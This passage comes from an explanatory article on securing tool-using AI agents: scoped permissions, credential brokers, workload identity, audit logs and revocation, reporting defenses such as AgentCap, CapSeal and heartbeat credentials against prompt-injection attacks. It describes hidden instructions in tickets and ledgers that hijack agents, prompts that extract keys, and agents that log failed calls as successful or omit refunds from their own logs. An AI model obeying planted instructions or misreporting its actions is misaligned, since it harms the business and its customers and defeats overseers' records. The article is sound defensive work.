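AgentCap also restricts agents after repeated refusals or abnormal results. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each such event multiplies the score by 0.7. After two events the agent loses its permissions to change data, and after three AgentCap suspends it. Under the refund rule above, a single refusal would reduce the score to 0.56 and block further refunds. Normal results raise the score so slowly that, by Suresh and Gao's formula, the agent would need 79 of them to get back to 0.8. A customer could exploit this by planting an instruction that the agent tries to follow, because the resulting refusal would stop it from making refunds for anyone else.

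### How well does AgentCap work?

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another collection of tasks with hidden instructions. The arrows show the change from the ordinary agent to the agent with AgentCap:

| Test and model | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack | Fall in completion without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
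| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

AgentCap's checks modestly reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, the agent completes three fewer with GPT-4o and seven fewer with GPT-5.4. These tasks fail when AgentCap refuses a call that lacks a prerequisite, combines incompatible permissions or contains a value with no trusted source.

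Some of the attacks that still worked with GPT-4o aimed only to make the agent write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from fields that nobody had labeled as untrusted. None of these attacks worked with GPT-5.4 in the test, but the policy still has the same gaps, so the zero successful attacks are a result of the model and AgentCap together.

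Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on the same AgentDojo attacks with GPT-4o. Progent and AgentCap stopped about the same share of attacks, so Progent let through more in this test than the 1.0% its developers had measured. Progent completed fewer tasks than AgentCap, both without an attack (68.04% versus 78.35%) and under attack (59.64% versus 74.88%). The model that wrote Progent's rules often restricted arguments to values it had predicted, which blocked legitimate calls with other values.

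The comparison favors AgentCap somewhat, because Suresh and Gao wrote its policies by hand after reading the benchmark's tools and user tasks, and few companies know their agents' future tasks that well. Suresh and Gao did finalize the policies before the tests, and they included no rules against particular attack texts. Each figure comes from a single run, and the tests did not include attackers who adapted to the defense. An attacker who knew which fields AgentCap trusted would try to plant values there.

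AgentCap is fast enough for ordinary use. It took a median of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 to verify one. Checking a chain of three delegations took 151.4 microseconds.

It also includes a tool that checks a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the tool found that no agent could ever delete a customer record, because one rule made deletion require a second permission and another rule prohibited holding the two together. That mistake was inconvenient but safe, and the tool also looks for dangerous ones, such as allowing an agent to both read sensitive data and send messages outside the company.

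### When a limit gets lost

An agent can do something nobody approved even when every check works correctly. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system records the content and recipient correctly in its policy, but when it issues a credential for the mail service, it reduces the policy to "may send mail". The mail service therefore accepts the credential and sends the summary to Bob.

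Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as a condition on the whole implementation:

```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

P is the policy that the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives all the effects that these allow, and α translates those effects into the policy's own terms. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy allows. The implementation must not allow any effect that the approved policy forbids. It may allow less than the policy does, but this prevents some useful work.

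In the mail example, the credential allows delivery to Bob, which isn't in ⟦P⟧. The condition therefore fails even before the agent sends anything.

The lamp refund runs the same risk because neither the scope "refunds:write" nor the retailer's payment key includes the order number or the 50-euro limit. The condition therefore holds only if every refund goes through a server that checks both.

To check the condition, the retailer also has to know what its tools do. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which describe the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and what it may change. A contract that omits an effect lets unauthorized calls through, and one that lists an effect the tool can't have may block useful work. Contracts also go out of date when the tools change. A refund tool could keep the same name and arguments but start sending customers' names to an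 analytics company, a disclosure Dana never approved.

Software can check the condition automatically only if the policy and contracts use a sufficiently simple logical language, the translation α misses no effects, and the agent cannot bypass the checks.

Enforcing a policy correctly doesn't help if the policy is too broad. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that checks every transfer of data against a capability specifying the purpose, kind of data, operation and destination. With narrow permissions, the program stopped all 45 attacks. Adding one outside web address to the permitted destinations, as a developer might for convenience, let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed, even though the program worked exactly as before.

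### Keeping keys away from the model

An agent that can read a broad key can bypass the gateway, and so can anyone who persuades the agent to reveal the key. A credential broker, like the wallet that Subramanian and Sengupta recommend, prevents this by holding the key and making calls for the agent.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system in which a small proxy next to each agent holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests. The proxy also limits the rate, size and destination of requests. An earlier audit had found keys scattered through start-up scripts and configuration files, some of which any user of the machine could read.

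Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, add narrower permissions to the broker:

1. The agent opens a session, and the operating system tells the broker which program is calling.
2. The agent asks to use a named key for a certain purpose, specifying the type of request, the server, the path and the structure of the data.
3. If the broker's policy allows this, the agent receives a handle that works only in that session.
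4. The agent sends its request with the handle, a sequence number, a unique number and the time, which let the broker detect copies.
5. The broker checks the request, adds the key, makes the call and removes any credentials from the reply.

In scripted tests, two systems that gave the agent its key directly revealed a web service's key in every trial with a prompt designed to extract it. CapSeal never revealed the key, and it added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request. The researchers also tried to make the agents use their keys on forbidden servers or paths. No agent did, even in the two systems without protection, so this part of the test provides no evidence that CapSeal prevents misuse.

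*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 probes that the software company Corvic ran against its own broker. The probes included searching the agent's files and settings for keys and sending requests to outside services that return whatever they receive. None of them found a key, but one connection failed because the broker put the key in the request's header when the service expected it in the web address.

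Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that a broker does little about keys that grant too much access. On their rough scale, where 25 is the worst score, a broker lowers the danger of a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the danger of an overly broad key only from 20 to 15. If the retailer's key can refund every order, it can still do so when the broker hides it from the model.

### Reducing what there is to decide

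Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that some leaks get past any per-call check that ignores a message's content and size. Suppose an agent is allowed to post a certain kind of comment where outsiders can read it. A harmless comment and one containing a secret can have the same sender, purpose, data label, operation and destination. The check has to treat them alike, so if it allows the harmless comment, it also allows the one with the secret.

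In trials of complete tasks, DelegateGuard let nine of 45 attacks leak data, all through comments on a public code repository. A monitor that scanned messages for the protected data stopped every leak, but only 20% of legitimate tasks were completed under it, because many of them had to send that same data to the right person.

One approach is to make each decision more intelligent. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a Google design that decides on each action separately, for employees and agents alike. According to Silverlock, a reasoning engine is behind every decision. Silverlock's own design, listed under 5 August 2026 in Cloudflare's *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, first limits what the agent can do, which leaves less to judge. The two approaches can be combined, because a reasoning engine can also work within a small set of permissions.

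In Silverlock's design, trusted software fixes the agent's maximum permissions before the task starts, and neither the agent nor a person can extend them during the task. When the agent reads protected data, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes permissions that the company has listed in advance. The software holds back the data until every component that enforces the rules has confirmed the change, so the agent never gets the data if one of them doesn't respond.

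Silverlock gives the example of an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night. At first, the agent has permission to download the report, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a result to the finance team. The report counts as protected data, so the agent loses access to the processor and to support cases before it sees the report's contents. The agent then reads a ledger entry with a hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. It tries to obey, but it no longer has permission to open a case. If it tries to connect to the processor directly, a separate network control blocks the connection.

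The agent can still post to the finance team, but only a status and some totals in a fixed format, with no free text. This greatly reduces the leak that Tran-Truong and colleagues describe, because a message in this format can carry little secret information.

Silverlock presents a design but no measurements, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network services the design relies on. The ratchet will block some legitimate work, especially while a company's data labels are crude. An agent that needs a lost permission back has to start a new task in a fresh environment. The ratchet also cannot stop leaks through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over.

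The method is easier to apply to a nightly report than to the retailer's support agent, which has to write to customers in its own words. The retailer could still apply it to the most sensitive material. For instance, once the agent has read a fraud report, it might have to choose from a few standard replies instead of writing its own.

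## How can an action be traced to an agent and to a responsible person?

In March, the retailer's accounts department questions the 40-euro refund that the support agent made on order 4711 in December. The payment company's record shows only the retailer's key. The retailer's own log shows "support-agent", but since December the retailer has run ten copies of that agent, reworded its instructions several times and replaced its language model. The accounts department must find out which of these programs made the refund and who allowed it.

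### What counts as one agent?

A company can give an identity to the language model, the deployed program, each running copy of that program (an instance) or each task. The choice affects what the log shows and how much work stops when the company revokes the identity.

| Identity belongs to | After a change of model or prompt | With ten copies running | Withdrawing it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model | a new model has a new identity, but a new prompt changes nothing | all ten share it | every agent that uses the model |
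| the deployed program | the identity usually stays the same | all ten share it | all ten copies |
| the instance | restarted copies get new identities | each copy has its own | one copy |
| the task | later tasks get new identities anyway | each ticket has its own | work on one ticket |

The model is a poor choice of identity because the support agent and an unrelated program that writes advertisements may use the same model. Giving the deployed program its own identity suits the retailer's permissions better, since they rarely need to change when somebody rewords the prompt. But if a new prompt causes the agent to refund lamps that arrived intact, the accounts department can identify the affected refunds only if each record includes the prompt and model versions.

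If each instance has its own identity, the retailer can stop one hijacked instance and keep the other nine working. But if the platform restarts that instance with the same ticket and saved notes, the replacement will read the same hidden instruction, even though it has a new identity.

The retailer can combine these choices by giving the deployed agent a permanent identifier and adding the instance, version and task to each record. There is no settled practice yet, and Booth and colleagues ask whether the details attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task.

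In many companies, the log doesn't show which deployed agent took an action because the agents share a credential. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms on which customers create an agent for each chat channel, code repository or automated process. The person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to set up credentials at the services it will use, so all of a customer's agents end up sharing one.

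Carleton's early draft would have the platform vouch for each agent under a permanent identifier that is separate from its display name and never reused for another agent. If the retailer renamed its support agent and gave the old name to a new one, someone reading a log with only display names would attribute December's refunds to the new agent. An identifier is unique only within the system that issued it, so the log must also include the issuer.

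### How does a program get its identity?

An identifier in a log is good evidence only if the program couldn't have made it up. Engineers already have a way to ensure this for workloads, which are programs running on a company's servers or in the cloud. A widely used standard is the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE). The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is developing a more general version. For the support agent, the process could work as follows:

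1. The retailer decides which software may use the identifier `spiffe://retailer.example/support-agent`, and where that software may run.
2. The platform starts the agent. A separate program collects evidence from the platform about what is running, such as a fingerprint of the software and details of the machine. This step is called attestation, and it doesn't rely on the agent's description of itself.
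3. If the evidence meets the retailer's rules, an issuer signs a credential that links the identifier to a public key. The agent's code holds the matching private key. The credential might last an hour.
4. When the agent contacts the refund server, its code presents the credential and proves that it has the private key.
5. The refund server checks the issuer's signature, the expiry time and the proof. It then decides separately whether this agent may make the refund.
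6. Before the credential expires, the platform repeats the attestation and the issuer supplies a new credential.

The agent's code can give the proof in step 4 through mutual TLS. If a proxy ends that connection and opens another, the refund server receives only the proxy's identity, so the agent's code has to sign each request instead. One of SPIFFE's credential formats is a bearer token, which involves no such proof.

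With this process, nobody has to paste a long-lived key into the agent's settings. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that such keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Attestation is harder for an agent on an employee's laptop. If the agent runs under the employee's own account, it can impersonate the employee, and the company may not know the agent exists. NIST recommends running such agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach.

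### Does this identify the agent or only its software?

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies workload identity to agents. It defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly calls a language model and other services until it reaches a stopping condition. Each agent gets exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier, and uses OAuth to obtain permissions.

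The draft by Kasselman and colleagues creates no new protocol. Its contributors, who work at companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, argue that developing separate protocols would duplicate work and that the results might not be compatible. The WIMSE working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own document.

One objection is that workload identity shows which program is running but not the purpose of its actions. Knowing the program is a fairly good guide to how ordinary software will behave, but not to how the support agent will. If an attacker hijacks the agent through a ticket, it still runs the approved software and holds the right key, so it passes every check in the list above. Kasselman and colleagues discuss the agent's purpose, which they call its "mission", but their draft does not cover how to translate a mission into permissions.

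The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a response to a NIST consultation, argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence that it behaves safely. The organization wants to require a safety certificate before agents act in sensitive settings. Certificates could help companies decide which agents to admit, but a test can't show how an agent will respond to an unusual ticket later, and its result may no longer hold once the agent's prompt changes.

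Attaching test results to a particular version of the agent makes more sense than treating them as part of its identity. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues allows this, because credentials can carry additional facts about an agent. An identity that covers only the program is still useful in an investigation, because the retailer needs to know which program misbehaved.

### A directory with sponsors

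Microsoft has added agents to Entra ID, the directory in which many companies keep their employees' accounts. The addition, Entra Agent ID, is now generally available and has four main objects:

| Object | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Agent identity blueprint | a template for one kind of agent, which also holds the credentials |
| Blueprint principal | represents the blueprint in a particular company's directory |
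| Agent identity | the account of one deployed agent |
| Agent's user account (optional) | a second account, for systems that accept only users |

In Microsoft's example, a company deploys a "Sales Assistant Agent" separately for North America, South America and several types of customer. Each deployment has its own agent identity, and all the identities come from one blueprint. The retailer could do the same for its shops in different countries. If ten copies of the agent share one agent identity, the log must still include a number for each copy.

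The directory also records who is responsible for an agent. Microsoft distinguishes owners, who manage the agent's setup and credentials, from sponsors, who are accountable for its purpose and decide whether it should keep its access. Dana approved the lamp refund, but an engineer may own the agent and the head of customer service may sponsor it. Dana should explain any refund she approved for the wrong customer, while the sponsor should explain why an agent that has misread tickets for weeks is still running.

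Microsoft's guidance on these roles requires at least one sponsor, but its overview of agent identities mentions only that they "can have" one, so the retailer should check that each agent has one. Sponsors also change jobs. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* lists automatic transfer of sponsorship as one of the directory's functions, but a new sponsor may know little about the agent.

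A blueprint concentrates authority over the agents created from it. According to Microsoft, agent identities have no credentials of their own, and the blueprint uses its credentials to obtain tokens for all of them. Permissions that an administrator grants to the blueprint can also pass to every agent created from it. Sharing a blueprint makes a large group of agents easier to manage, and an administrator can stop them all from authenticating by disabling it.

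But someone who gained control of the blueprint's credentials could act as any of its agents, and the action might then be logged under an uninvolved agent. One overly broad permission could also affect all of the blueprint's agents. The retailer can reduce both risks by giving the refund agent its own blueprint and granting sensitive permissions only to individual agent identities.

Administrators can filter Entra's sign-in logs to show only agents. Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs reach Microsoft's mail, files and other services. According to Microsoft, Graph's activity logs record agent identities as applications and agents' user accounts as users, so an investigator has to combine these logs with the sign-in logs to find out which requests came from agents.

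A directory also lists only the agents that have been registered. If Dana gives a password to an agent from outside the company, that agent won't appear in the directory, and its actions will look like Dana's. NIST's August post describes this kind of credential sharing as common.

### What should the record of a refund contain?

Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum contents of an audit record. It must identify the agent, any person or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. It also needs a number that links related entries, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access with its cause. For a refund, the retailer should add the exact arguments and the result. The record for the lamp might look like this:

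```
request:     refund-60218
time:        10:05:40 UTC, 5 Dec 2026
person:      dana
agent:       support-agent-17, copy 4
version:     prompt 32, model 5
task:        lamp ticket
delegation:  dana > support agent > refund server > order service
grant:       grant-88213 (order 4711, up to 50 EUR, until 10:15)
arguments:   order 4711, 40 EUR
decision:    allow
reason:      ticket open, order matches, total within limit
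effect:      payment company returned 40 EUR, reference P-7702
```

The refund server takes the names from verified credentials, and the order number and amount from the call it checked. The payment company supplies the reference on the last line. None of these entries should rely on the model's account of events.

The reason in the record is the rule that the refund server applied. The model may also give its own reason, such as a photo of the crack, which the retailer can store separately. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their intent in a verifiable way. A signed log can prove that the model stated a purpose, but not that this purpose explains what it did.

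The record also needs good evidence that Dana agreed. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires the approval to correspond to a grant from the authorization server, so a click in the agent's own window is not enough. Even a genuine approval is weak evidence if Dana gets so many requests that clicking "allow" has become a reflex, a risk NIST warns about.

The log should also record refused actions. If the agent tries to refund 500 euros on order 4712 while working on the lamp ticket and is refused, that entry may be the retailer's first sign of the hidden instruction.

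### Why shouldn't the agent keep the log?

A hijacked agent that keeps its own log can omit refunds it shouldn't have made. Even without an attack, a model may log a failed call as successful. The log is more reliable if the component that allows or denies each call writes it, because the agent can't change that component's records.

But that component can also make mistakes. If its programmers add logging as a separate step, they may forget it for some decisions, or the log may give the wrong agent or outcome. Suresh and Gao address this in AgentCap by creating the decision and its record in the same branch of the program, from the same values. When AgentCap approves a call, it puts the record's identifier into the permission token before signing the token, so anyone who later examines it can find the decision behind it. When AgentCap refuses a call, it records the exact reason and issues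 no token.

Suresh and Gao list the agent, permission, declared purpose, token identifier and reason as the values for this record. The retailer would have to add the order number and the amount.

Someone with access to the log could still edit it afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by giving each record a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

```
fingerprint(n) = SHA-256( fingerprint(n−1), record(n) )
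```

SHA-256 turns any data into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. If someone changed a recorded refund from 40 euros to 400, its fingerprint and all later ones would no longer match.

A hash chain doesn't reveal that its newest records are missing, because the remaining ones still match. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds 450 dollars just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. After a restart, the shorter chain passes every check, and nothing shows that the record of the refund is missing.

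Shaw tested a system designed to prevent this. It stores a record of each decision before returning the decision to the agent's code, and it returns no decision if it can't store the record. In 70 runs, Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks. Across 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision that the system returned. When Shaw changed the settings so that the database confirmed records before they reached the disk, crashes in five runs destroyed seven records of decisions that the system had already returned, but every chain still passed its checks.

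The retailer also has to decide what happens when the system returns no decision. In the product Shaw tested, the agent's code by default lets the call run and records that no decision exists, but it can be set to refuse the call instead. The default may be acceptable for reading a ticket, but the retailer should change the setting for refunds.

### Receipts from the service that acts

A record showing that a refund was allowed doesn't prove that the refund took place. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests received no answer although the log contained a decision, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the caller had stopped waiting. An agent that refuses to act without an answer wouldn't have acted on any of these decisions, but an auditor who treated each "allow" as an action would have counted them.

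*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a pair of records to narrow this gap. The system signs the first record before it sends a request, and includes a fingerprint of the request it approved. The second contains a fingerprint of the request it actually sent, so the fingerprints would differ if an error changed 40 euros to 400 in between. Munoz matches these records to the minimum contents that Kasselman and colleagues require, but the existing software doesn't yet record the person the agent acts for.

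Both of these records come from the sender's side. To show what happened at the payment company, the retailer needs a receipt from it with the request number, order, amount, result and time. If the payment company signs the receipt, the retailer can't invent or alter it without detection. The accounts department can then compare the receipts with the recorded decisions. A receipt without a matching decision suggests somebody has bypassed the refund server. If a decision has no receipt, the refund may have failed, or only the reply may have been lost, so the retailer should ask the payment company before trying again.

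Receipts don't show whether the lamp was really broken or whether Dana understood the request. They also depend on the service's cooperation. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues includes the WIMSE method for signing web requests, but using it to sign replies as well is optional.

### Privacy and volume

Detailed records help investigators, but they also reveal a lot about customers and employees. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people behind them. If an agent works only for Dana and uses the same identifier everywhere, several companies could combine their logs to follow Dana's work.

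Kasselman and colleagues advise against exposing a user's identity to unrelated services. The payment company could receive a code in place of Dana's name, and the retailer could keep the list that links codes to clerks. They also recommend logging a token's identifier or hash instead of the full token, so that someone who reads the log can't use the token.

Hashing is less useful for hiding short values. If the retailer hashed its order numbers, anyone with the log could hash a million possible numbers and look for matches. It is safer to restrict who can read the log, delete old records on a schedule, and refer to sensitive documents such as fraud reports without copying them into it.

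Careful logging also takes time. In Shaw's tests, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. The system could typically handle 58.5 decisions per second for one customer company while answering 99% of them within half a second. That would be about five million decisions a day, far more than a retailer needs for refunds. At 2 kilobytes each, that many records would fill about 10 gigabytes a day.

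These figures come from one laptop. A company whose agents read thousands of files a second would need a faster method. Shaw cites another prototype that stored 27,193 records per second when it held them in a buffer, but only about 242 when it waited for each to reach the disk. The retailer could store the record of each refund before the money moves and save records of routine reading in batches, though a crash could erase a few of them.

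### NIST's project

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues published a concept paper on agent identity for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). They asked how to keep tamper-proof logs and how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorization. The standards under consideration include SPIFFE, OAuth and SCIM, which lets companies create, update and remove accounts across several systems. The project would initially cover agents inside companies but not those from untrusted outside sources.

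The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST drew on the public comments in an August post, where it concluded that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. In October, NIST followed the post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

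NIST has also released a summary of the comments. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence") lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", with feedback now welcome at any time. The demonstration was still being planned in November. It is meant to lead to a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products.

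## How is an agent's access withdrawn?

Tracing a bad refund to copy 4 of the support agent doesn't prevent the next one. Suppose an administrator sees at 10:07 that this copy is refunding orders that don't appear in any ticket, and wants to cut it off. The administrator can revoke a token, a grant, a link between two agents, the agent's identity or the rights of the person behind it, but each choice leaves something else running.

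### What to withdraw

| The retailer withdraws | This should stop | This may continue |
|---|---|---|
| one access token | calls that use the token | the agent's requests for new tokens |
| Dana's grant to the agent | new tokens under that grant | tokens already issued, and grants from other clerks |
| the link from the agent to a helper | the authority the helper got through that link | authority the helper got from another agent |
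| the agent's identity | new logins by the agent | tokens already issued, API keys, and helpers with their own identities |
| Dana's own right to make refunds | new refunds on Dana's behalf | refunds the agent makes on its own authority |

Revoking a single token is the weakest way to withdraw access, because the agent's code can request another under the same grant. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) therefore lets a request to revoke one token also cancel others from the same grant, where applicable.

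Disabling the agent's identity is more thorough, but restoring an earlier version of the agent can undo it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that the restored version may regain its old identifier, along with authority that the company had revoked. They would give it a new identity and decide its permissions afresh, even if its code is identical to the old code. Any budget that the agent had already spent would not be restored.

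*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for an identity provider or a security tool to ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens at once and require a new login. The retailer could use this when a person leaves or changes jobs. For Dana, it should revoke the tokens the support agent holds on her behalf, but not the one the agent uses on its own authority for the nightly search for missing parcels. If the agent's sponsor leaves, the retailer has to appoint a new one or switch the agent off separately.

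A company can revoke an agent's access and still keep the agent in its records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that investigators can still look up an agent that is no longer in use. It also lists reasons for revocation that don't arise with employees, such as a new prompt or model, tampering with the agent's memory, and the removal of a tool. Suspension is probably the right choice for copy 4 until somebody has read its tickets.

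### How a revocation reaches the service

The exposure window is the time between the decision to revoke and the moment the old authority stops working. At 10:07, copy 4 may hold a refund server token that expires at 10:15. Whether copy 4 can use the token during those eight minutes depends on how the refund server checks it.

With short expiry, the authorization server withdraws an agent's access when it stops renewing the token and the old one expires. No message has to reach the refund server. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest token lifetimes of about five minutes.

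The standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues defines a revocation endpoint, an address at the authorization server where a program can report that it no longer needs a token. The authorization server then updates its records. A refund server that checks only the token's signature and expiry time never consults those records, so it continues to accept the token until it expires. The revocation request is also meant to come from the program that holds the token, and a hijacked agent has no reason to send one.

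The records are useful because services can look them up live. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes how a service can ask the authorization server whether a token is still active. The refund server can do this on every call or reuse each answer for a short time, such as 30 seconds.

A status list records whether each of many credentials has been revoked. The issuer gives each credential a position in a long string of bits, publishes the string, and changes one bit to revoke a credential. A service can download the list and check thousands of credentials against it, but it won't detect a new revocation until it downloads the next version.

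An identity provider can also send a message as soon as something changes. The Shared Signals Framework specifies how to deliver these messages, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events to send, such as the end of a user's session. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design that keeps an agent's keys in secure hardware, uses these messages to destroy the keys when the identity provider revokes access. The agent then can't sign new calls, even to a service that hasn't received the message. However, *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) found that a receiver can store the message while gateways behind it still accept the old permission, so delivery doesn't prove that access has ended.

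Finally, the retailer can route the agent's calls through an intermediary and switch that off. Alice's forwarder worked this way, and a credential broker can too. In the IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (July 2026), agents receive wrapped credentials that don't expose the underlying OAuth tokens, so they can't use those tokens after the intermediary stops. Switching off the intermediary takes effect on the next call, provided the agent has no other route to the service.

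### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Lookups, status lists and pushed messages all need a working connection to some other system. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a method that works without one. An agent that starts helpers signs a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the helpers can't use their credentials without a recent one. To cut off the helpers, the operator only has to stop the agent that started them.

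For a helper of the support agent, it would work like this:

1. The support agent derives a key for the helper and issues a credential tied to the agent's own heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds, the support agent signs the number of the current ten-second period and sends the result to its helpers.
3. When the helper contacts the refund server, the server sends it a random challenge. The helper signs the challenge together with the latest heartbeat.
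4. The refund server checks both signatures, using a public key it stored earlier. It then uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is at most three periods old.

Suppose the operator stops the support agent just after it sends the heartbeat for the period that begins at 10:07:00. The refund server accepts that heartbeat during the same period and the next three, so the helper loses access at 10:07:40. In general, with a maximum age W, an interval H and a clock error ε:

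```
exposure window ≤ W + H + ε
```

Here that is 30 seconds plus 10 seconds plus any clock error.

Deochake tested this with five GPT-4o-mini agents and a shorter interval, with a limit of 20 seconds. After the operator stopped their parent, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made another 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds the test covered. Agents with heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the one-hour tokens would have allowed roughly 14,000 calls before they expired.

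In another test, an agent followed an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on, but all ten of its calls failed. Deochake also stopped the top agent in a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, and the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds.

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on a comparison of 40 seconds with an hour. The improvement over five-minute tokens is 7.5-fold. When the network is working, a lookup whose answers are reused for 30 seconds withdraws access slightly faster than heartbeats do, so the main advantage of heartbeats is that they also work during an outage.

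Heartbeat-based revocation depends on accurate clocks. When the service's clock was 30 seconds slow, the exposure window grew to 70 seconds. A fast clock makes valid heartbeats look too old, so the service may refuse helpers that nobody has revoked. Lost heartbeats can also cause wrongful refusals, but the effect is mild. In simulation, losing 10% of heartbeats caused 0.15% of legitimate attempts to fail, and losing 30% caused 1.24%.

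If a parent crashes, its helpers also stop working. More seriously, a thief who steals the parent's heartbeat key can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely, and the company then has to replace the public key stored at every service. Deochake would therefore keep the heartbeat key in secure hardware. Heartbeats also don't show whether an agent is working correctly. If nobody notices that the support agent has been refunding the wrong orders, its heartbeats continue and its helpers keep working.

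### How many calls get through?

The damage during an exposure window depends on how fast the agent works:

```
calls after revocation ≤ calls per second × exposure window in seconds
```

For an agent that makes two calls a second, the limits are:

| How the service checks | Longest exposure window | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| expiry only, fresh 60-minute token | 3,600 seconds | 7,200 |
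| expiry only, fresh 5-minute token | 300 seconds | 600 |
| ten-second heartbeats, accurate clocks | 40 seconds | 80 |
| lookup, answers reused for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 |
| pushed message that takes effect in 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 4 |

The token figures assume the agent got a new token just before revocation. If revocation comes at a random point in the token's life, the average is half as large.

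If every call were a 50-euro refund on a different order, 7,200 calls would cost the retailer 360,000 euros and 60 calls would cost 3,000. But if the token covers only order 4711 and the refund server keeps a running total, the retailer can't lose more than 50 euros, however long the token lasts. The exposure window matters more for permissions that the retailer can't narrow this much, such as permission to read any customer's tickets.

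*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) uses the same formula to argue that an agent's speed is itself a security risk. It proposes limiting each credential to a number of calls instead of a period of time. After 50 calls, for example, the agent must request a new credential, and a faster agent does so sooner. The authorization server refuses the request if the company has revoked the agent's access.

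Parakhin simulated an agent that made 100 calls in each unit of time. After revocation, a token that lasted 60 units allowed 6,000 calls, while a credential limited to 50 calls allowed 50. The simulator uses the formula's assumptions, so these results confirm the arithmetic but don't measure delays in real systems. In a simulated bank with ten slower agents, the call limit had no advantage over expiry. An average of 32.3 unauthorized calls succeeded with the call limit, 29.9 with expiring tokens and 14.9 with pushed revocation.

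A low limit also means frequent renewals, since an agent with a limit of ten needs a new credential every ten calls. The services have to share a single count, because five services that each allowed 50 calls would allow 250 in total. As Parakhin acknowledges, a hijacked agent could use its remaining calls for whatever does the most damage.

### What frequent checks cost

If ten copies of the support agent each make two calls a second, looking up the token on every call takes 1,200 lookups a minute. Reusing each answer for 30 seconds reduces this to 20 a minute. Five-minute tokens need two renewals a minute for all ten copies, and 60-minute tokens need one every six minutes. An authorization server can easily handle any of these loads for one retailer, but the difference matters for a company with 100,000 agents.

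Lookups also take time, but Subramanian and Sengupta think quick revocation is usually worth the extra delay. In one of their designs for delegation between agents, each token refers to the token it came from, and the service checks every token in the chain. This lets the retailer cut off any branch, but each extra link adds to the delay. They also mention cryptographic accumulators, which let a service check a token against a compact published value but are complex to manage.

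It is harder to decide what the refund server should do when the authorization server doesn't respond. If it accepts tokens that it can't look up, an attacker can keep a revoked agent working by blocking the connection. If it rejects them, an outage stops every refund in the company. Short token lifetimes also make outages more disruptive. In a ten-minute outage, every five-minute token expires, but only about one in six 60-minute tokens does.

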